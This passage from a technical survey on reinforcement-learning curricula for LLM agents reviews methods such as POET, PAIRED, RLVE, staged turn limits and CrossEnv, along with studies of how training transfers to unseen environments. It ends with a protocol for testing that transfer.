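These exchanges can help even on an easier course. In one run, the walker on level ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. The program copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump over them. The program then moved the upright walker back to level ground, where it scored 349. The crouching walker scored only 309 with the same amount of training.

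Wang, Lehman and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had produced and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them. The best scores in five tries on each were 18, 40 and 14. The walkers had learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles, because a fall costs 100 points. The researchers also tried training walkers on a single sequence of courses, from level ground up to each target. This often worked for the easiest class of target but fell well short on the harder ones. When they stopped POET from moving walkers between courses, it solved no courses in the hardest class.

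The comparison with a single sequence favours POET somewhat. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and the sequence got only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to each target. That budget excluded training on POET's other courses, up to 20 of which were active at a time. Each POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. POET also produces a set of specialists, whereas most developers want one general agent. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original algorithm still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

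### PAIRED and regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 are hand-picked numbers for one game. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a measure that needs no such numbers. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. A designer builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train. The designer's reward is the regret:

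regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

U is the total reward an agent earns in the maze. If a wall cuts off the goal, both agents earn nothing and the regret is 0. If the maze is an empty room, both succeed and the regret is close to 0. The designer is rewarded only for mazes where the antagonist does better than the protagonist, and the antagonist's success shows that these mazes can be solved. If quick solutions earn more, the designer does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the designer must build a harder one. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes the result as a curriculum along the boundary of the protagonist's capabilities.

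Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with two simpler maze designers. One placed walls at random, which rarely produces anything like a corridor. The other was rewarded only for the protagonist's failures, which encourages impossible mazes. On a hand-designed labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with the second designer and 0% for those trained on random mazes. On another hand-designed maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

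True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible agent, which the antagonist only approximates. A solvable maze that neither agent solves has an estimated regret of 0, just like an impossible one, so the designer gets no reward for building it.

In practice, Dennis and colleagues estimate the gap between the agents by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. If success is worth 1 and both agents succeed half the time, the estimate is close to 0.5 even though neither agent is better. The designer therefore also earns rewards for mazes that the agents solve only some of the time, the kind GRPO can learn from. With an LLM, though, running a second agent would greatly increase the compute needed for training.

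### RLVE: a separate difficulty setting for each generator

RLVE, the source of the list-sorting example, uses a simple rule instead of a designer. Each of its 400 problem generators has numbered difficulty levels that start at 0 and have no upper limit. For each generator separately, the program of Zeng and colleagues does the following:

1. It draws the level of each new problem at random from a window of levels, which at first contains only level 0.
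2. It records how often the model is right at the top level of the window.
3. After at least eight problems' worth of attempts at that level, it checks the accuracy. If this is 90% or more, it adds a harder level to the window. Either way, it starts counting again.
4. If the window now holds more than four levels, it drops the easiest.

A model that has passed level 6 in sorting would practise on levels 4 to 7. The list has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers at level d, or about 6 at level 7 and 20 at level 20.

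The rule has two weaknesses. The window never moves back down, so practice doesn't get easier if the model loses a skill. And if a faulty verifier rejects one in five correct answers, the measured accuracy averages at most 80%, so the difficulty will hardly ever rise.

The researchers wrote all 400 generators by hand, taking problems from programming competitions, mathematics, logic puzzles and other sources. Many use problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. The Sudoku generator removes numbers from a complete grid, and the integration generator differentiates a function and sets the result as the problem. The problems can therefore become harder than the developer knows how to solve.

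To test adaptive difficulty on its own, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on sorting and on multiplication. With the level fixed at 0 or 1, the model soon mastered every problem, and the share of useful problems fell to zero. With levels spread from 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable. That range was a weak comparison, since by the formula a list at level 100 would have about 41,000 numbers. Levels 0 to 20 were a better choice and matched the range of the test, but adaptive difficulty did as well or better.

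They then trained four models on 256 generators at once. After 400 training steps, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the generator and the model. Using a fixed range of levels 0 to 20 for every generator gave consistently worse results than adapting the levels. At least 8 of those 21 levels were harder than any the adaptive runs had reached, so a narrower fixed range might have done better. But no single range would suit every generator, because the same level can be much harder in one generator than in another.

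The number of generators mattered too. Zeng and colleagues trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 generators and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other generators. Each increase improved the results for every model. Since one generator can supply unlimited problems, they attribute the gains to the variety of problems rather than their number. However, they tried only one set of each size, so the result for a single generator may depend on which one they picked. The test problems also came from the same suite as the training problems.

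The RLVE paper trained models on all 400 generators and tested them on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic. The first model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on a fixed set of 136,000 problems. About 1,100 GPU-hours of training with RLVE raised its average score by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more GPU-hours on the old problems raised it by only 0.49. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive difficulty, because any fresh supply of problems might have helped.

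A second comparison used fresh problems on both sides and started from another 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had not yet had RL on reasoning problems. With the same number of training steps, RLVE scored about 2 points higher than DeepMath-103K, a fixed set of mathematics problems that cost about $138,000 to build. Some of RLVE's lead came from the programming and logic benchmarks, which DeepMath-103K was not designed for. The two did about equally well on AIME, a mathematics competition.

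None of these problems involves tools. A developer could apply the same rule to a calendar by letting the level set the number of people who must attend a meeting, but would need to find a suitable setting for every environment.

### Letting the model set its own difficulty

A developer can ask the model to choose the next round of practice instead of using a fixed rule. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Trainee to Trainer* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a planning puzzle. Several pieces have to cross a grid to their goals without colliding or falling into holes, and sometimes one has to wait for another to pass.

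The puzzle generator has three settings for each of eight grid sizes: the share of puzzles with that size, the proportion of holes, and the proportion of puzzles in which a piece must wait. After each of three rounds of GRPO, the model receives a count of its failures by type and grid size, then writes new values for these 24 settings. A program makes sure the values are allowed and generates 4,000 new puzzles. All the training puzzles have two pieces, while the test puzzles have three, four or five. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles for which the model gave a valid solution.

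| Pieces | Before training | Trained with fixed settings | Settings chosen by the untrained model | Settings chosen by the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 |

The current model chose better settings than the untrained model, which at first limited practice to the four smallest grids. The current model included all sizes, but only 5% of the puzzles, and then 3%, used the largest grid. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that RL made the model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses.

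The gain depended heavily on the model's prompt. Adding details of the RL algorithm and the reward lowered the score on three pieces to 38.8%, below the result for fixed settings. The researchers picked the best of six prompts by its results on the test puzzles, which probably inflates the final scores. The fixed settings were a weak baseline because they came from a single random draw. A comparison with a simple rule like RLVE's would show whether the model's judgement adds anything.

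The paper also reports that the trained model beat larger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those results, the larger models solved the puzzles themselves, without training on them. They didn't choose settings for the Qwen model, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better at designing practice.

### Why long tasks are hard to learn

Longer tasks are harder even when each step is easy. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it can't recover from a mistake, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99²⁰ and 0.99¹⁰⁰).

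Early in training, agents are much less reliable than this. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 12% of 20-step tasks, and 65% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. At 50 steps, it completes only 0.5% of tasks, and 4% of groups contain both. Lengthening a task can therefore remove nearly all of GRPO's signal, even if no single step gets harder.

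The signal that remains is also less precise. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to rearrange a department's meetings and fails because of one wrong deletion. GRPO penalises the 99 correct calls as much as the wrong one, an example of what RL researchers call the credit assignment problem. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so GRPO reinforces calls that appear equally often in successes and failures about as much as it penalises them. Over many attempts, the wrong deletion should stand out. But longer attempts contain more calls that differ by chance, so finding the ones that matter takes more attempts.

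### Lengthening the interaction in stages

A developer can start with a low limit on the number of turns and raise it after a set number of training steps, while keeping the tasks and rules the same. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this method ScalingInter-RL in *AgentGym-RL*. The agent first learns to solve what it can in a few turns, then has room to explore longer solutions.

Xi and colleagues compared raising the turn limit in stages with keeping it fixed in a search environment. With a fixed limit of ten turns, rewards rose quickly and then collapsed. With five turns, training was stable but stopped improving at a lower level. Raising the limit in stages gave the best final result and used less computation. They attribute the collapse to noisy rewards, difficulty in assigning credit and a tendency to learn useless habits, but they didn't test these causes separately.

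The table compares 7-billion-parameter agents trained with ordinary RL and with the staged limit.

| Benchmark (% success) | Ordinary RL | Staged limit |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Search questions | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | 92.2 | 96.7 |

The staged limit was better on all four, but the differences are small. The WebArena scores suggest a test of about 50 tasks, so the staged limit's lead there is two tasks. The paper also reports ordinary RL's WebArena score as 16% in the text but 22% in the table. The training curves are better evidence for Xi and colleagues' method than the final scores, because a run that collapses is useless however well it started. But the curves come from only one environment.

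### From one service to several

In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) built longer tasks that span several simulated services, such as booking a restaurant that fits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. They first made the services' data consistent, so that the hotel has the same address in the booking service and on the map. Training then goes through five levels.

| Level | What a task involves | Training tasks | Average steps in the reference solution |
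|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One service | 800 (SFT) | 4.7 |
| 2 | Two services in one field, such as travel | 579 | 4.8 |
| 3 | Three or more services in one field | 620 | 8.7 |
| 4 | Three or more services across fields | 600 | 12.7 |
| 5 | As level 4, plus a question to the user | 355 | 13.8 |

Levels 2 to 5 use GRPO with a reward that gives partial credit for each check that passes. An attempt that passes eight of ten equally weighted checks without breaking any rules earns 0.68, while one that passes three earns about 0.26. The agent can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt fails, as long as some pass more checks than others, but GRPO still doesn't identify which call caused the difference in reward.

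The longest training tasks needed 14 tool calls. Yu and colleagues tested the agents on 40 tasks that needed 16 to 18 calls and 40 that needed 24 to 28. Between levels 1 and 4, the agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters improved on both sets. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, got worse on the longer tasks late in training. All three agents went through the same levels with the same tasks, so the later levels may have been too hard for the smallest. RLVE would have held it at an easier level until it was ready.

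These scores give the average share of checks passed, which can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. An agent that gets each call right 95% of the time would complete 49% of 14-call tasks but only 24% of 28-call tasks, even if it passed most of the checks in both. The results show that practice on shorter tasks helps with longer ones, but not that the agents can reliably finish a 28-call task. The benefit of practice on shorter tasks fits the earlier finding that agents trained with RL cope well with harder tasks in a familiar environment.

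Yu and colleagues also compared training on the levels in sequence with training on levels 2 to 4 mixed together. After similar amounts of GPU time, the agent trained in sequence succeeded more often at every level. Short tasks take less GPU time, so it also completed more attempts in that time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two runs differed in batch size and other settings, so the order of the levels may not be the only cause.

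Training on tasks that combine services seems to teach agents something that single-service tasks don't. Starting from the same SFT model, the 8-billion-parameter agent correctly reused earlier results in 11.7% of cases after RL on multi-service tasks, compared with 1.7% after RL on single-service tasks. It met every requirement of a joint task in 8.3% of cases after multi-service RL and in none after single-service RL. These percentages suggest only about 60 cases, so 8.3% would be five successes. On outside benchmarks, the fully trained agent's score rose from 1.7 to 10.8 on a shopping test and from 14.4 to 23.6 on a test of everyday assistant work, but only from 11.5 to 12.3 on τ²-Bench.

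### How open-ended are these methods?

In every method here, people decided in advance what could vary, even though Wang, Lehman and colleagues hoped for a process that could keep inventing and solving new challenges forever.

| Method | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground | Five settings, each with a maximum value |
| PAIRED | Start, goal and walls of a maze | No other kinds of object |
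| RLVE | Difficulty level of each generator | 400 hand-written kinds of problem |
| *From Trainee to Trainer* | 24 settings of one puzzle generator | Grids of at most 10 × 10 cells |
| ScalingInter-RL | Number of turns allowed | The existing tasks |
| CrossEnv | Which services a task combines | The services already built |

A process can be open-ended in difficulty or in the kinds of challenge it produces. RLVE is open-ended in difficulty because its levels have no maximum, although the runs on 256 generators had reached only level 12 after 400 steps. None of the six is open-ended in the kinds of challenge it produces. POET, for example, can widen a gap up to its maximum but can't invent a new kind of obstacle, such as a locked door. A generator can still surprise its developer within the space the developer defined, as when PAIRED's designer produced maze-like corridors that nobody had described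 to it.

CrossEnv gets the most variety out of existing services. A pool of 100 services gave 51,566 candidate tasks, and its developers can add more services. The 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose by 16 percentage points on pairs of familiar services that had never appeared together in training, and by 28 points on pairs that had. New combinations are therefore harder than familiar ones and probably worth practising. But combining a calendar with a hotel service doesn't change how either one handles permissions.

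A language model that writes environments as code can go beyond a fixed list of settings. *Agent-World*'s diagnosis loop, for example, uses one to write new tasks in areas where the agent is weak. This approach is limited by what the model can write and check correctly. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tried using leading models to write problem generators for RLVE, but had trouble getting clear instructions, varied valid problems and reliable verifiers without human help. Newer models probably do better.

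For many developers, a bounded generator is enough for a long time. It stops being useful for training when the agent succeeds almost every time at the hardest settings and nearly all groups have identical rewards. If the agent still fails in real use by then, harder versions of the same tasks won't help, and the developer has to add rules that the generator could not produce.

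## Testing whether training transfers to unseen environments

Developers test whether training helps an agent handle unfamiliar rules by holding some environments out of training and scoring the agent in them before and after. Transfer is the change in score caused by training in the other environments. It can be negative, and it depends heavily on how much the held-out environments differ from the training ones.

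### A ladder of four tests

Researchers who say that an agent "generalises" may mean anything from handling a new request in a familiar calendar app to doing a different kind of work. The table lists four tests, roughly from most to least similar to the agent's training.

| Test | For an agent trained on the calendar | What a gain shows | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same rules | Requests and databases it has not seen | It learned more than particular answers | Test tasks built from the same templates as training tasks |
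| New combinations of known environments | The calendar together with a hotel service it also knows | It can carry results from one service to another | The same pair in earlier training data |
| New interface | The same calendar with its tools renamed | It reads tool descriptions and does not just repeat old calls | Earlier data that already used the new names |
| New domain | Online shopping or fixing software | It learned habits that are useful outside calendars | Earlier training on shopping or software |

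Success on tests close to the training environments is a poor predictor of success on more distant ones. RandomWorld's agents did very well with new tools from the same generator but hardly improved on outside benchmarks. Yu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent gained less on new pairs of services than on familiar pairs. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which generates problems with hidden rules, reports an average gain of 0.56 on the kinds of problem used in training and 0.63 on new optimisation problems. The gain fell to 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems that changed the structure of the decisions or limited how the agent could probe for information. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests at increasing distances from training, using harder versions of 13 kinds of training puzzle, ten kinds of puzzle not used in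 training, and outside benchmarks such as questions about images.

A developer can also change a rule while keeping the tool names the same, for example by adding an approval step to the calendar's permissions. This isolates the ability that environment scaling is meant to teach.

A test that seems far from the training environments can be near if it overlaps with the training data. Developers usually check for overlap by searching for copied text, which finds a test question pasted into a training set but misses a thousand newly written conversations that follow the same airline's refund policy as the test. Comparing scores before and after RL doesn't fully solve this problem, because RL may strengthen a skill that earlier SFT on similar material had already taught.

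### Renaming the tools

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested agents on new interfaces with a method that is easy to copy. They renamed the actions in 16 environments but left the tasks, the effects of each action and the written descriptions unchanged. One version replaced the action names with synonyms, and another replaced them with meaningless symbols.

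AgentLM-14B, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on recorded trajectories, scored 61.2 on the original WebShop, an online shopping environment, but only 4.4 and 3.1 on two versions with renamed actions. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, scored 46 on the original and 56 and 51 on the renamed versions. Some fine-tuned agents kept calling actions by their old names even though the prompt listed the new ones. Lin and colleagues found the same failure in Sokoban.

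Renaming can also change which model scores higher. In ALFWorld, the household text game, SFT raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 46 to 51. On the renamed versions, the fine-tuned model scored 36.5 and 37.5, while the original model scored 47 and 52. A developer who tested only the original interface would have missed these losses of more than 10 points.

Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuned agents often still beat their untrained versions after renaming, but by a smaller margin. GPT-5-mini, which did not have this fine-tuning, also fell from 36 to about 1 on the symbol version of WebShop, so that version may be harder for reasons other than habit. The study covers only SFT, so it doesn't show how much agents trained with RL depend on familiar names.

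### One environment for training, four for testing

To test transfer to new domains, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then ran each agent in all five: WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions by search), TextCraft (a crafting game), ALFWorld and BabyAI (a grid world where the agent moves and picks up objects). The table gives the 7-billion-parameter agents' scores, averaged over eight attempts per task.

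| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

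Training raised the larger model's score by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in held-out environments. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. The held-out gains were therefore about 7% to 8% of the gains in the training environment. Of the 40 held-out scores across the two models, 28 rose and 12 fell.

The choice of test environment strongly affects the conclusion. BabyAI scores rose after every kind of training, by an average of about 11 points for the larger model, so using only BabyAI as a held-out test could suggest strong transfer from almost any training. ALFWorld scores fell by about 1 point on average, and SearchQA scores did not change. The researchers suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft need less background knowledge. They also note that ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives a model new to the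 environment no information about what went wrong.

### Why some skills carried over and others did harm

Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's shopping score by 18.5 points, the biggest gain on any held-out environment. The untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar, then pick the wrong kind of item from the long page of results. In the example the researchers analysed, the trained agent searched for the key details and chose the right product. In PhantomEnvironments, agents learned a related habit of splitting a question into separate searches, which also carried over to real questions.

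Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's score on WebShop, a shopping environment, from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step, and the researchers conclude from the model's attempts that it came to depend on that list. WebShop provides no list, so the model often failed to produce a usable action. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The explanation could be tested directly by hiding the list in some BabyAI training attempts and checking whether the larger model's WebShop score still falls.

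To explain what transfers, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* that pretraining and SFT supply individual skills, such as writing a correct command. RL then mainly shapes habits for combining those skills, such as inspecting files before changing them, checking results and giving up on an approach that keeps failing. In their agents' attempts at command-line tasks, these habits predicted success better than the presence of particular skills did, scoring 0.74 compared with about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

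That is a correlation, and an agent may repeat itself because the task is already going badly. But the explanation fits both shopping results, because searching for key details is useful in many environments, while waiting for a list of valid actions is useful only in those that provide one.

Negative transfer also occurs between tasks that look alike. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model separately in each of six social environments and tested each version in all six. Transfer was clearest between environments with similar interaction structures. Training on job interviews helped in most of the other environments, while training on a calendar task lowered average performance in the others.

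The Qwen agents' failures also changed outside their training environment. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* used GPT-5-mini to sort failed attempts into eight types. In WebShop, agents trained there contradicted or forgot their earlier steps in 4% of failures, compared with 22% for agents trained elsewhere. In SearchQA, over a fifth of failures came from guessing without looking anything up, whether or not the agent had trained there. Overconfidence, where the agent believed it had the answer and stopped checking, made up more than 10% of failures everywhere. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each problem occurred overall.

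### Harder tasks, second environments and forgetting

Transfer between easy and hard tasks in the same environment was much stronger. The researchers split each environment's tasks by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. Training that model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The gain was smaller in SearchQA, where training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, and training on hard questions raised it to 27.0.

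The researchers recommend training on easy tasks first, then hard ones. That order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so it is a reasonable default, though it doesn't always work best. Training also made agents more efficient. The smaller model needed 10.8 turns per BabyAI task before training and 4.2 after training on easy tasks.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter agents that had already trained in one environment in a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. On average, the agents lost only 2 points in their first environment, but in three pairs they lost more than 5. The largest drop came from training in TextCraft and then SearchQA, which lowered the TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6.

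The researchers also say that the agents did at least as well in the second environment as agents trained only there. But in their full results, the agents scored lower than those trained only in the second environment in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all pairs. For example, an agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for an agent trained only in BabyAI.

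Training in a second environment hardly improved transfer. Across all 20 pairs, scores in the three unseen environments were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. An environment that hurt transfer on its own also hurt it in a pair. Training in TextCraft alone raised the shopping score to 38.3, but adding BabyAI lowered it to 23.0.

Training order made a large difference in some cases. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while those trained in the opposite order scored 25.0. The researchers suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good environment to train in first.

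Training in all five environments one after another gave about the same results as mixing their tasks together, although ALFWorld and SearchQA scores sometimes dropped noticeably during the sequence. The researchers tried only a few of the possible orders. No environment was held out for testing, so these runs measure how well one model can hold several skills.

### A less favourable result with another model

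Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that RL in one environment mostly hurt performance in others. They trained the model in one of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or the science game SciWorld) and tested it in the other three. They averaged results over several saved versions of the model and repeated each run with three random seeds.

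The base model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the main comparison started RL after SFT on examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. RL then raised scores in the training environment by 36 points on average, but all 12 held-out scores fell, by an average of 4.4 points. Because of the SFT, these three environments were not strictly unseen when held out, so part of the drop is forgetting.

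The SFT also reduced how much performance the model lost during later RL on tasks the SFT data covered, but it made losses worse on other tasks. WebShop was in the SFT data, and after RL on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell by 56% without SFT and by 11% with it. Sokoban was not in the data, and after the model was trained on WebShop, the Sokoban score rose by 2% without SFT but fell by 36% with it.

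Realistic training environments did not preserve other skills better. Training on Sokoban or SciWorld harmed those skills least, and training on ALFWorld harmed them most. Liu and colleagues link the differences to how much text the agent reads at each step and how much planning a task takes, though they caution that four environments are too few to be sure.

They tested the effect of the amount of text directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw. With the added text, agents trained on WebShop scored a third higher in total on held-out environments, almost as high as before RL. Agents trained on ALFWorld or Sokoban scored 6% to 7% higher but remained below their pre-RL scores. The extra text therefore reduced the drop in held-out performance but produced little new skill.

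Written reasoning mattered more for transfer than for performance in the training environment. An agent trained on ALFWorld with reasoning scored 30.5 on WebShop, while one trained without it scored 1.0. The difference on ALFWorld itself was much smaller, so a developer who tested only there could drop the reasoning to save compute and not notice that the agent transferred worse.

### Many tool servers

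*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger transfer. It describes how Amazon further trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. One stage was RL in Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues' set of 1,000 generated tool servers. The team started with 10,000 tasks and discarded those that its own model always or never solved, which left about 2,000.

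This stage raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, from 35.0 to 42.8, and the score on the retail part of τ²-Bench from 74.0 to 83.8. Scores on four tests of mathematics, science, programming and following instructions also rose slightly, so the training did not weaken the model's existing skills in these areas.

The benchmarks' tasks were new to the model but resembled work it had already trained on. The first training stage was SFT on 9 million examples, about 40% of them general tool use, including recorded work with MCP servers and a dataset made in the style of τ²-Bench. Chang and colleagues searched the SFT data for text that matched the benchmarks and found none from τ²-Bench or MCP-Atlas, though they acknowledge that such a search can miss some leakage. The gains came after SFT, so the RL stage probably caused them. But RL may have improved the model's use of familiar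 kinds of service more than its ability to handle unfamiliar ones. A model trained without the τ²-style data would provide a cleaner test.

### One computer, many subjects

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models in a single environment that resembles an ordinary computer, where the agent can run commands, edit files and declare that it has finished. The training tasks were questions about documents, such as news articles and academic texts, which the researchers stored as files so that the agent had to find and read them.

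They then tested the agents in the same computer environment on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following. As a control, they trained the same models on the same material as plain text, without the computer. The table shows the average change across the six areas when the models used the computer.

| Model | After text-only RL | After RL in the computer environment |
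|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | +2.4 | +10.0 |
| Qwen coding model, 30 billion parameters | −0.4 | +2.3 |

The small model gained most in mathematics, where its score with a computer rose from 32.5 to 53.3. Before training, it used the computer poorly, scoring higher in mathematics without it (46.0) and taking an average of 24 turns per task. Training cut this average to 7. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to use the environment. The larger model could already use the computer, and most of its average gain came from long-document tasks. Its scores fell slightly in biomedicine and instruction following.

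The test used new subjects but the same commands and rules, so on the ladder it counts as new tasks under the same rules. It shows that one flexible environment can support many kinds of work, which may be enough for a developer whose agent will always have a computer. It gives little evidence about whether the agent could handle a different set of tools.

The training material also mattered. When the documents appeared in the prompt instead of in files, the small model's average gain fell from 10.0 to 5.4 points. Training on mathematics problems gave an average gain of 8.0 points, while training on software engineering gave almost no gain outside software. Cheng and colleagues conclude that having to explore the files strengthens transfer.

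### Practising changes of state

*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu et al., 2026) replaced human-written tasks with goals taken from the environment itself. A program takes random actions and records what the agent would see at each point. The agent then starts from the same position, receives one of these records as a target, and earns a reward if it reaches a state that looks identical. In a calendar, the agent might have to reproduce a list of permissions that random calls had created.

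To test transfer, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in ScienceWorld (which Liu and colleagues call SciWorld), then trained it further with ordinary RL in ALFWorld.

| Training before RL in ALFWorld | Final ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1 |
| Human-written tasks in ScienceWorld | 86.9 |
| Target states in ScienceWorld | 89.4 |

Both kinds of ScienceWorld training ran for the same number of steps, so the advantage of target states over human-written tasks doesn't come from longer training. One explanation is that random exploration leads the agent to many actions that the written tasks never need. But the 2.6-point difference, about seven tasks out of roughly 270, could be due to chance. The two games are also similar, since both involve moving between rooms and handling objects through text commands.

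The agent had trained in ALFWorld before the test, so the result shows a better starting point for learning, not an ability to handle ALFWorld without training there. Target states work only where a program can reliably reproduce and compare states.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Where training took place | Model | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* | One environment | Qwen2.5, 7B | Four other environments | +3.4 |
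| Liu and colleagues | One environment | Llama 3.1, 8B, after SFT | Three other environments | −4.4 |
| Chang and colleagues | Tasks from 1,000 generated tool servers | GLM-4.5-Air, 106B, after SFT and three stages of RL | Two tool-use benchmarks | +7.8 and +9.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | One computer environment, varied questions | Qwen3, 4B | Six subjects in the same environment | +10.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | ScienceWorld target states, then ALFWorld | Qwen3, 4B | ALFWorld | +3.3 |

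The Amazon model was trained on up to 1,000 tool servers and transferred better than models trained in one environment. Supporters of environment scaling would stress the difference in the number of environments. But the gap could also be due to the Amazon model's much larger size, its training on millions of examples of tool use, or the similarity between its tests and its training.

Similar interfaces probably explain much of the transfer. Agent World Model, MCP-Atlas and τ²-Bench all give the agent a list of described tools to call, and Cheng and colleagues' agents kept exactly the same tools. An agent that moves from BabyAI to WebShop has to use a different set of commands. SearchQA and WebShop also have different commands, but transfer between them was strong because both reward good searches.

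Whether training in one environment raises or lowers scores in another can depend on the base model. ALFWorld training raised the Qwen2.5 model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 and lowered the Llama model's from 38.3 to 30.5. The two teams used different training settings and scoring, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference. In a closer comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 and a Gemma 3 model on identical mathematics data, and their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

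Results can differ even between tests with the same name. In Wang and colleagues' tests, their 8-billion-parameter Agent World Model agent gained 7 points on τ²-Bench. When Yu and colleagues ran the released agent and its base model, both averaged 11.5%. Their version of the benchmark includes banking tasks, and every model did poorly on it, including Claude Haiku 4.5 at 20%, so the conditions must have differed substantially. The result of a transfer test depends on details such as the prompt, the number of turns allowed and the model that plays the customer.

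### A protocol for testing transfer

A developer can apply the following steps to a calendar agent or any other.

1. Choose the held-out tests before training. Include new requests, a familiar service in a new combination, a copy of the calendar with renamed tools, a copy with one changed rule, and at least two unrelated domains. Some should come from a different generator or team.
2. Run the untrained model on all of them. Replace any test where it scores close to 0% or 100%, since neither leaves room to see both gains and losses.
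3. Search all earlier training data, including SFT, for the tests' tools, policies and types of task as well as for copied sentences. Report what overlaps.
4. Train controls with the same compute. One should practise in a single environment, and another should earn rewards only for using the correct format. If both improve as much as the main agent, the variety of environments was not the cause.
5. Decide when to stop training without looking at the held-out scores, and repeat the training with at least three random seeds.
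6. Keep the prompts, turn limits and any simulated user the same before and after. Use enough tasks to detect the expected change.
7. Report every score, including the worst, and retest older skills that the agent needs to keep. Read a sample of failures to see which habits carried over.

The number of tasks in step 6 matters because most measured transfer is small. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of the result is

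√(p(1 − p)/n)

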